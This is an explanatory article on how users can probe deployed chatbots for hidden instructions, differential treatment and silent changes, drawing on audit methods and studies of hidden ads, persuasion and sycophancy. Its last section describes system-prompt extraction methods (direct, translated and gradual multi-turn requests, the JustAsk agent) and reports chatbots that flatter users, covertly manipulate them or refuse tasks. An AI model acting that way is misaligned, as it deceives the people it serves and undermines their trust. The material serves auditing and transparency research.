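# What users can find out about an AI model by testing it themselves

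## What a user sees of a deployed model and what stays hidden

A deployed AI model is one that a company runs as a service for other people, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A user types a message and reads an answer, but nearly everything that shaped the answer stays on the servers of the provider, the company that runs the model and decides what users get. Testing a model from outside means sending it messages and studying the answers. People mostly do this to find out whether the model is following instructions they can't see, whether it treats them differently from other people, or whether it has changed.

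All of these questions are partly about what the provider has built around the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) distinguishes the model, a fixed set of numbers produced by training, from the deployed system, which is the model plus all the layers the provider adds around it. Users only interact with the system. The paper's argument is theoretical. It covers what a provider could do and offers no evidence that any provider secretly steers answers. But most of the layers are ordinary engineering, and the providers' own help pages describe several of them.

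### From the message to the answer

Before a user's question reaches a chatbot's model, software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of instructions from the provider, or from a business that has built its own assistant on the provider's model. The chat window normally doesn't show it. For example, an electronics shop could instruct its assistant to name the shop's own brand first when a customer asks which laptop to buy, and the customer would see only the recommendation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and uses that version in only some of the conversations where Claude can't search the web. Every other conversation uses an unpublished version. A user who has read the published prompt may therefore still not know whether their own conversation uses it.

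ChatGPT can also draw on information about the user from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some answers have a list of these sources underneath, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out factors that shaped the response. The memory summary in the settings is also incomplete. Even with memory off, OpenAI still uses some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

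Two people can also send the same words and get different answers by design, because the limits on a model can depend on the user's account. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they raise, the times of day they log on and how long the account has existed. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI moves an account that looks like a teenager's to a version with tighter limits on, for example, violent or romantic roleplay. OpenAI tells users when it moves them out of the adult version, and the settings show which version an account has, but not how close the account is to the cutoff.

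Safety classifiers, automated checks that look for risky requests, then screen the message. Anthropic runs them on every request to its recent models. They cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger one even when the typed question is harmless, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The company is also working on using "account trust signals", but does not list them. A provider can quickly change the threshold of such a check. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, and that the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

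That switch is an example of routing, which means sending a request to one of several models or settings according to rules the user may not see. Routing is called a fallback when a safeguard flags a request and a weaker model answers it. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice tells the user about the fallback, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moved emotional conversations to a different model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), but The Decoder reported that users who didn't ask got no notice. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported, and dropped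 the secrecy after protests.

Most routing is more mundane than this. Which model answers in ChatGPT depends on the user's plan, the thinking level they choose and whether a new release has reached their account. Another model may take over after a user hits a usage limit, according to the early December 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The page's October version also mentioned automatic switching for safety. The December version doesn't, though the switching may still happen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October also warned that some paying subscribers might find a different model in their default presets for ChatGPT Work, one of the company's products.

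A model uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to predict what comes next in a text. A provider can replace the weights with retrained ones and keep the model's name. OpenAI did this openly in 2026, when it released a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, as 9to5Mac reported. For users who missed the announcement, the model's answers were the only evidence of the change.

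The weights yield a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In a process called sampling, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The provider chooses how random the draw is, through a setting called temperature, and can also change the probabilities. One way, described by Camargo, is to add a bonus to the scores of favoured words just before the draw, which raises their probability and lowers that of the rest. If a model would name two laptop makers equally often, and the provider makes one of them one and a half times as likely as the other, the split becomes 60 to 40. The other maker still comes up, and there is no hidden sentence for a user to extract. Watermarking already uses the same mechanism for a harmless purpose, shifting word choices so that software can later recognise machine-written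 text.

Last, a filter may check the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's safeguards can block a request before the model writes anything, or stop an answer midway. The user sees the interruption but not the rule that caused it, and the provider can tighten or loosen that rule with no visible change until an answer triggers it.

### Which layers bear on which question

"Does it treat me differently?" refers here to differential treatment, a systematic difference in answers to the same request that depends on who is asking. "Has it changed?" covers both announced updates and covert changes, in which the provider alters the model, its settings or its system prompt without telling users.

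| Layer | Hidden instructions? | Different treatment? | Change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, their normal place | Yes, if several versions are in use | Yes, with any edit |
| Memory and account data | Possibly, in remembered text or files | Yes | Yes, as chats accumulate |
| Safety classifiers | No, but a block can look like one | Yes, if account signals count | Yes, when thresholds move |
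| Routing | No | Yes, by plan, rollout or usage limit | Yes |
| Weights | No, but trained habits can look like them | Yes, through clues in the message | Yes, after retraining |
| Sampling settings | No, but a bias can look like one | Yes, if the bias depends on the user | Yes |
| Output filters | No, but a cut-off can look like one | Yes, if account signals count | Yes, with new rules |

A change in any layer can alter a model's behaviour, so of the three questions, whether the model has changed is the easiest to confirm, but the cause is the hardest to identify. Hidden instructions are the hardest to confirm because several other layers can produce the same behaviour, though they are the easiest to trace because they sit in few places. A chatbot that won't discuss a competitor's laptop may have been instructed not to, or may have learned to avoid the subject in training.

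### Why the same request gets different answers

Even if the provider changes nothing, two identical requests rarely get identical answers. This is mainly due to sampling, because a random draw at every token soon makes two answers diverge. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

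The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0 instead of 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the resulting small difference occasionally changes which one the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer had this effect, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics chips also altered answers, especially in models that reason at length before replying. A provider that moves its service to new machines may therefore alter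 some answers even if the model stays the same.

A tester can learn almost nothing from two screenshots with different answers. It is more useful to compare how often each kind of answer appears over many requests.

### Telling a difference from luck

Suppose two friends each ask a chatbot the same medical question 20 times, in a fresh chat each time. One gets 7 refusals and the other gets 3. The null hypothesis is that both accounts have the same refusal rate and the gap is due to chance. If the chatbot refuses each of them a quarter of the time, chance alone produces a gap of four or more in about one in five such comparisons. Anyone who concluded from this evidence that the chatbot treats the two accounts differently would run a high risk of a false positive, which means finding a difference where there is none.

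Testers usually accept a difference only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When there is no real difference, up to one in twenty tests will still show one, so when thousands of users look for oddities, some will find a convincing one by chance.

The remedy is a larger sample, which means sending more requests. With 200 requests per account and the same proportions, 70 refusals against 30, luck is no longer a serious explanation for the difference. A larger sample also raises the power of the test, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If the true refusal rates were 35% and 15%, a test with 20 requests per account would miss the difference more often than not, while one with 200 would nearly always detect it. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report of no difference unless it gives the number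 of requests. The requests also have to be made in separate conversations. Twenty repeats inside one conversation are closer to a single observation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for each new one.

### One account, several accounts, the API

Most people have one account in the chat product. It shows them the system with every layer in place, which is what they care about, but their tests can be saved in the account's memory and affect later answers. (ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out memories and custom instructions.) One account is enough for a paired test, in which two requests are identical except for one feature, such as the name signed at the bottom. A tester needs several accounts to learn how the provider treats other accounts, and even then an update may have reached only some of them.

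Software sends requests to a model through an interface called the API. A short script can use it to ask the same question 500 times, but the API leaves out much of the chat product. Anthropic's updates to its apps' system prompts don't apply there, and its automatic fallbacks are off until a developer configures them. An API test is cleaner than a chat test but examines something slightly different, so the chat product may have changed even if the API's answers stay the same.

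*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to examine an online system for discrimination. They are based on the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the version for job applications, researchers send employers matching résumés under names like "Emily" and "Lakisha" and count the replies. A code audit examines the program itself. A noninvasive user audit surveys people about their normal use or collects records of it. A scraping audit sends repeated queries, often through an API. Someone who retypes a question in one account is doing a slow version of this. A sock puppet audit uses accounts with invented profiles, and a crowdsourced audit has many real people submit what the system showed them.

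Of the audit designs that Sandvig and colleagues described for researchers, two look feasible for lay people testing the chat product: a sock puppet audit with a handful of accounts, and a crowdsourced audit. A code audit needs the provider's consent, a user survey needs a sample that covers all the groups in question, and scraping at any useful scale means using the API instead. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design the most promising, partly because invented accounts carry legal risks and partly because they doubted that a few testers working by hand could gather enough data. Volunteers can organise a crowdsourced audit on their own, and *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) later studied this practice. Customers of the travel site Priceline had already done something similar when they pooled their hotel bids on a forum and came to suspect that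 the "average bid" shown on the site was false.

### Three strengths of claim

Whether such a test is enough depends on how strong a claim the tester wants to make. The weakest claim is that something differs, and the tester can establish it by counting answers and showing that they diverge by more than chance explains.

To show that a model's answers differ because of some factor, a tester needs an experiment in which only that factor varies. A careful paired test can do this for something the tester controls, such as a name in the message. Answers alone generally can't show that a particular layer inside the provider's system caused the difference. Camargo shows that whatever pattern of answers a model produces with a hidden bias in its sampling, a different model without that bias could produce exactly the same pattern. A user who finds that a chatbot favours one laptop maker has found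 a real bias, but it could come from the training text, the system prompt, the search results or the sampling.

Showing that a system's bias is deliberate nearly always requires evidence from the people behind it. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often one of American's, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. This was good evidence of bias, but the proof that it was deliberate came from the airline's president, Robert Crandall, who told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. On YouTube in 2012, some uploaders tagged videos that had revealing thumbnails as "responses" to popular news clips, so that the site's software was more likely to recommend them to people who had just watched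 the news. An outsider counting recommendations might have suspected a policy, but Sandvig and colleagues saw no ill intent by the software's designers.

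## What people notice, miss and imagine without running a test

Most people who suspect that a chatbot is biased or has got worse are relying on an impression and haven't counted anything. Researchers can measure how accurate such impressions are by secretly steering a chatbot, letting people use it and then asking what they noticed. Several groups have done this since 2024, in studies of advertising, politics and personal advice.

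### Advertisements inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 people they would be judging a chatbot's personality. About a third used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used one with a hidden system prompt instructing it to mention a chosen product "subtly and smoothly" whenever the topic allowed. Half of this second group also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. Participants did tasks such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter, then chatted freely. The average conversation contained about eight advertisements.

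Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the product links for references. About half of the people with the "Sponsored" link on their screens missed it. Among people who used GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the experiment, those who got unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who got none.

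Some participants recognized the advertising, often because they knew how other chatbots behaved. One called it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT. Comparing chatbots becomes less useful as more of them carry advertising. Several companies were experimenting with it by the time the study appeared in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), and in May 2026 OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT with a promise that they wouldn't alter its answers, according to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). Tang and Shin advise users to be wary of little-known brands and sudden changes of tone. This might help users spot a clumsy advertisement, but not one for a well-known brand such as LinkedIn.

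*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured both what people chose and what they noticed. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book they expected to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing freely would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and which. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

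| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

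Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those who talked to the covertly persuasive one did. Those who noticed a bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. In the two groups steered only by the order of the books, people who suspected a bias did little better than chance at naming the favoured books.

The openly persuasive chatbot clearly favored sponsored books. It gave them an average of 67 more words than the others and praised them far more often. It also added caveats to competing books or described them flatly, and this was the best predictor of a sponsored choice. To catch it, shoppers would have had to notice what the chatbot left out about books they had never heard of. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar problem with an opinionated writing assistant. Participants accepted only suggestions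 they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented.

People may look more carefully when choosing a mortgage than when choosing a cheap e-book in one short session, because more is at stake. But they would still be looking at one chatbot's answers with nothing to compare them to.

### Political slant and personal advice

People are better at noticing a partisan slant, which they may be more used to thinking of as bias. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, talked to a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text made the model liberal or conservative for some of them and left it neutral for the others. Among people with a slanted model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. The analysis did not account for how many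 people thought the neutral model was biased, so some of the 54% may have been guessing.

The slanted models influenced people from both parties. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services with a model's advice. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, such as safety or fairness, which could give readers a one-sided picture even if they agreed with every sentence.

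Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who recognised the slant resisted it better, though they warn that their sample may have been too small to show a difference. Similarly, the warning and labels in the book experiment made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw sycophantic AI (AI that is flattering or too ready to agree), but not how much it influenced them.

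A chatbot with a hidden aim can sway people who ask it for personal advice. Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found in a trial with 233 people that a chatbot with only a covert objective could sway financial and emotional decisions about as well as one that also had a set of psychological tactics. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some groups had a hidden aim such as promoting paid products. Automated ratings of how manipulative a conversation looked didn't correlate with how far the person's beliefs moved, so watching for pushy language may be a poor defence.

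People notice manipulation more easily when it is blatant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 12 volunteers talked to a manipulative adviser. They often recognised its intent on their own, though a warning shown after its third reply may have helped. One had felt that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers made the adviser subtler for the main experiment, with 488 people, where an interface that named the tactics and the hidden aim cut the shift in beliefs by 78%. That interface, which ordinary users don't have, worked far better than the "Sponsored" labels, perhaps because it showed people which sentences were meant to sway them.

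### The update that users caught

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The company didn't announce it because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside account of the episode, describes users complaining that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week users had talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

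OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

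The public rejected a model that the test group had liked, which is odd because the results of later experiments have mostly matched the test group's reaction. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a sycophantic model more than one that wasn't. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an AI with an objective persona lower on respect and satisfaction than even a heavily flattering one.

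Two things may explain the difference, though both are conjecture. First, ChatGPT's regular users remembered how the model had talked the week before, while people in an experiment usually see only one chatbot, and for the first time. Second, a minority of users can cause an outcry. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them had disliked the new tone, that would have been five million people, all of whom got it within two days and could discuss it with each other. In an A/B test, the average would hide such a small minority. Quite possibly, most users noticed nothing or enjoyed the new tone.

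### GPT-4's "winter break"

In late 2023 users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behaviour wasn't intentional, as reported in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* A theory spread that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and was doing the same because its system prompt contained the date.

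Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this by repeatedly sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API. The system prompt gave the date as May in half the requests and December in the rest. In the figures Willison quoted, the 477 answers for each month averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of 5%. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, gave a probability of less than one in four million.

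Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of the answers don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* This is probably a minor problem with 477 answers on each side, because the averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve even when the individual values don't. Some users also had trouble reproducing the result, CIO Dive reported, which is a stronger reason to doubt the theory. But Lynch's figures imply that individual answers typically varied by about 630 characters around the average, so a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap.

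The theory spread with an impressive number attached, but it was never confirmed, and it would have explained the complaints poorly even if Lynch's result had held up everywhere. He had compared two dates on one task, not December's ChatGPT with October's. Nobody would notice 200 characters missing from an answer of 4,000, and users were complaining about outright refusals. They may well have been right that the model was doing less work, even if the theory about the cause was wrong.

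### Why a model can seem to get worse

A model can also seem to decline when it hasn't changed. Answers that amazed someone in the first week look ordinary by the tenth. People who succeed with easy tasks move on to harder ones, where any model fails more often. They probably also remember one serious failure better than many routine successes. These explanations are plausible, but they are still conjecture about chatbots, and a half-hour experiment can't test them.

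There is better evidence that people find faults once someone has suggested where to look. Tang and colleagues noticed that most participants began to dislike the advertisements only when the questionnaire turned to the subject. Salvi and colleagues exposed three groups to a persuasive chatbot. In those groups, the share of people who kept their book rather than take a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned which books were sponsored. The books had not changed, though what people learned about the sponsorship was true.

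*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed some participants a label before the chat that identified the chatbot as an AI, and later asked everyone whether they remembered it. Of the 509 people who had seen no label, 150 reported having seen one. Almost all of them knew that they had been talking to an AI, so some may have inferred that there must have been a label.

A post asking whether anyone else has noticed ChatGPT getting worse could work in much the same way as that survey question, though nobody in these studies tested it. Many people would also be ready to agree with the post. If only one user in 100,000 gets a run of bad answers by chance in a given week, that is 5,000 people among 500 million. The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had measured declines in GPT-4's performance on some tasks months before the "winter" complaints,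 and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had similar complaints in 2026.

### Which changes people can see

The flattering version of GPT-4o greatly changed the style of the answers, and it reached everyone almost at once. Users can reasonably expect to notice another change like that without running a test. We can't tell from this episode which of its features mattered most, but the experiments give some idea. The first version of the manipulative adviser was so heavy-handed that people spotted it without comparing notes with anyone. The persuasive bookseller wasn't subtle either, yet more than three quarters of its customers reported no bias, probably because it promoted only certain books and they had no unbiased bookseller to compare it with.

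People can't notice small changes without running a test. If it takes 140 answers per version to reliably detect a 5% difference in length, no one will notice it in a week of normal use. When a change is limited to one topic, people who never raise that topic won't see it, and many of those who do will take the changed answers for ordinary advice. Differences between users are probably the hardest to notice. Someone who gets worse advice than their neighbour sees only their own, which may be perfectly sensible, so reading it carefully won't reveal the difference.

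## Recovering hidden instructions and checking that they are real

A hidden instruction is one of the few influences on a chatbot that a user can sometimes read. It is text that stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, so users can ask the model for it. They often get something that looks like a system prompt, but finding out whether it is the real one takes more work. Security researchers call recovering hidden instructions "prompt extraction" and mostly study it as an attack, because many businesses treat their prompts as trade secrets.

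### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A chatbot's software joins the system prompt and the user's message into a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins. The model can therefore copy the system prompt as easily as a paragraph that the user pasted in. When a chatbot refuses to do so, it is because of the model's training, a line in the system prompt or a filter on the answer.

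In *RepeatLeakage*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that repeats text draws on its input or on knowledge stored in its weights. They had three small open models complete a fact, such as "The capital of France is", and repeat the same sentence. Then they added random noise to the model's internal representation of one of the nouns. In Llama 3, the average probability of the right answer fell from 92% to 40% for the facts, but only from 75% to 69% for the repetition. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they scored only the first word of the repeated sentence and never added noise to that word.

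In their other experiment, they put 90 system prompts that had leaked from OpenAI's GPT Store, a shop for customised chatbots, into the same three models and asked the models to repeat them. One request produced a nearly exact copy 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. But every model had a prompt to repeat, so the results don't show what a model produces when it has none.

### Ways of asking

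The simplest way to recover hidden instructions is to ask for them directly. Another way is to ask for them in a different form, such as a translation or a structured list, which can work because a model's training against disclosure may not cover unusual requests. A third way is to start with general questions about how AI assistants work and move towards the assistant's own rules over several turns.

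Gradual questioning is the method most likely to produce invented instructions, because by the tenth turn the user has described the sort of document they expect and the model's own earlier guesses are part of its input. In one case that researchers counted as a success, an 11-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex ended with requests for a template, framed as a fictional example. The template may resemble the model's real instructions, but it may equally be a plausible invention.

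A refusal isn't good evidence either. In July 2025 a user asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and got a message that it couldn't be shown. The user then asked whether this was because the instructions forbade it, and the model answered yes. Willison reported this as secrecy but later added that it might be a display bug, because the page seemed unable to show the formatting tags in the prompt. Another user got some text out, but Willison pointed out that it might be the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web.

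Extraction also gets harder as products get more complicated. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one existing method on 150 prompts, from simple ones of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of 4,000 or more. Results got steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and were worse still when the tester could see only the model's final answer, not its intermediate steps.

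### What did JustAsk recover?

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about how often extraction works. Their program, JustAsk, is an AI agent that has 28 ways of asking a model for its hidden instructions and learns as it goes which ones work on that model. In January 2026 they ran it on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts for each.

The researchers didn't have the real instructions for most of the models, so they judged success by whether the extracted texts agreed with each other. Software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the closer two lists are, the more similar the texts. The researchers measured how similar the texts were when JustAsk repeated one approach and when it switched to another. They averaged the two results to get a consistency score and counted a score of at least 0.7 as a success. All 41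 models reached that score, 33 of them after a single request to reflect on their own guidelines.

JustAsk did well on products whose prompts can be checked. The text it got from one of the helper agents in Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to a version that other people got by unpacking the software. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the similarity to xAI's published prompt was 0.89. Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, and the JustAsk team's website, *System Prompt Open* (2026), reports that their January extractions were 85% to 95% accurate when compared with it. But one extraction missed two whole sections, and another added brief reasons that weren't in the source.

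These results show that JustAsk can recover a prompt that exists. The headline figure of 41 out of 41 also depends on the assumption that texts which agree must come from a real prompt. But a model with no system prompt may produce the same made-up instructions every time, because companies train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the training data is full of text about AI assistants.

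Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one API. A request sent that way normally contains only what the sender puts in it. The researchers don't report how many of the models had a system prompt, and they describe no step to exclude those without one. They could have run some of the 23 open-weight models on their own computers with an empty system prompt and checked the consistency scores. If those scores had also been above 0.7, a score above the threshold would not be evidence that a recovered prompt was real.

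Much of what the researchers reported could be a stock story. Only Grok gave its prompt word for word. For 68% of the models, JustAsk got a basic identity and generic principles, which any assistant could produce from training. The paper's worked example of a success is two answers that each name a developer and promise to be helpful, be honest and decline harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5 at first described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The researchers recorded a success after further questioning, but the denial may have been true.

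The models' mistakes about who made them support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 41 (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, but still counted as successful extractions. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on how JustAsk asked. A company is very unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own system prompt, so these answers almost certainly came from training data that included text from other companies' chatbots.

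Zheng and colleagues defend the consistency score by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt in experiments where they knew the prompt. But all of those experiments had a prompt to find, so they don't show how the score behaves when there is none. They also note that many of the extracted texts contain the priority rules and constraints that researchers have documented in real system prompts, but a model could have learned about these in training.

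A stricter threshold would have made the result less striking. At 0.80, 30 of the 41 models would have passed, and at 0.85 only 19. But it wouldn't have solved the problem, because a model can repeat a stock story very consistently.

The models may still have had hidden prompts, because an API sometimes adds text that the user doesn't see. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, although he hadn't supplied it. So OpenAI was adding at least some text. Some of JustAsk's 41 texts are probably real, and Grok's is. The published results aren't enough to tell whether most of the others are.

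The experiment on defences has a similar weakness. The researchers gave four models known prompts and measured how closely the text JustAsk recovered matched them. A one-line instruction not to share the prompt cut the average similarity by only 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, and a long warning that described the extraction techniques cut it by 18.4%. However, the researchers had built the known prompts from the same models' descriptions of themselves in the main experiment. A model that described its usual principles without revealing its prompt could still have received a high similarity score. The figures suggest that a "do not reveal" line makes little difference to what a user gets, but they don't show how much of the hidden text leaked.

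Elaborate techniques added fairly little to a plain request in tests on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, which is useful to people without an AI agent of their own. A plain request reached a similarity of 0.80, and the full method with ten attempts reached 0.89.

### Checking an extracted prompt

Someone who has extracted a text can test it in several ways. The checks below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

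To check whether a recovered prompt is real, a tester can ask again in new chats, with memory and web search turned off, and compare the exact wording. Because of sampling, an invented text usually changes from one chat to the next, while a copied one keeps its odd phrases and punctuation. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several approaches, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. Answers that match only in general meaning are much weaker evidence, as JustAsk's results show. Even identical wording can mislead if the model has memorised another model's prompt. JustAsk reports that Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, began some answers with the known opening of GPT-4's prompt.

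**Other accounts.** If a stranger gets the same 300 words, the text didn't come from the first tester's saved memories or custom instructions. The model could still have memorised it in training, since both people are using the same model. If the stranger gets a different text, both texts may still be genuine, because a provider can run several versions of the instructions at once.

A convincing extracted prompt contains odd, specific details that the model couldn't have learned in training and wouldn't guess. Today's date is one, though it shows only that some hidden text exists. A developer named Tommy Hughes extracted a longer text from GPT-5 that set the length of its answers to 3 on a ten-point scale and included the unexplained line "Juice: 64". Willison couldn't reproduce it but thought it was probably accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. The earlier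 leak is also a reason for doubt, because leaked text on the web can end up in training data, where the model could have learned the wording.

Testers can check an extracted prompt by seeing whether the model behaves as the text predicts. If the prompt of an electronics shop's assistant contains a rule to recommend the shop's own laptops first, the tester can ask for a recommendation in 20 fresh chats, then do the same with the underlying model through the API without the rule. The best rule to test is one whose effects nobody has noticed yet, because a model can easily make up an instruction that explains what the user has just complained about. Willison asked GPT-5 about its length setting and it answered "about 3/10", which matched Hughes's text. Counting the words in its answers under different settings would have been a better test.

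**Client software.** Programs that run on the user's computer often send the system prompt from there, so the user can read it without asking the model for it. Google and OpenAI publish the source code of their command-line programming tools. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes an instruction in the files of OpenAI's tool, Codex, that forbids GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures. OpenAI later posted a command for running Codex without that line, so anyone could test its effect. Claude Code's prompts weren't public in June 2025, but Willison read them with a program that recorded what the tool sent to Anthropic. This is very strong evidence of what leaves the computer, but the provider's servers can add text afterwards. The prompt of an ordinary chat website never passes through the user's computer.

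Users can check extracted instructions against the provider's published prompt if that text is complete and up to date, but few companies publish one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models as of July 2025, and Meta and DeepSeek hadn't disclosed those of their own chat services. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, although xAI has also published Grok's. Anthropic's archive starts in July 2024, but in 2025 Willison had to rely on leaks for the part that tells Claude how to use its tools. An extracted passage that is missing from the archive therefore isn't necessarily invented.

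Similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading the two texts side by side. Li and colleagues compared a made-up instruction to access a user's calendar with two other versions, using BERTScore, a common measure of how closely two texts match. A version that said the model must refuse to access the calendar scored 97 out of 100, while a rewording that kept the original meaning scored 87.

### Comparing answers with Prompt Detective

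Levin and colleagues published a statistical version of the behaviour check, Prompt Detective, in 2025. They designed it for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt, but a user can also apply it to an extracted text. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the procedure and adapts it to look for political and religious slant.

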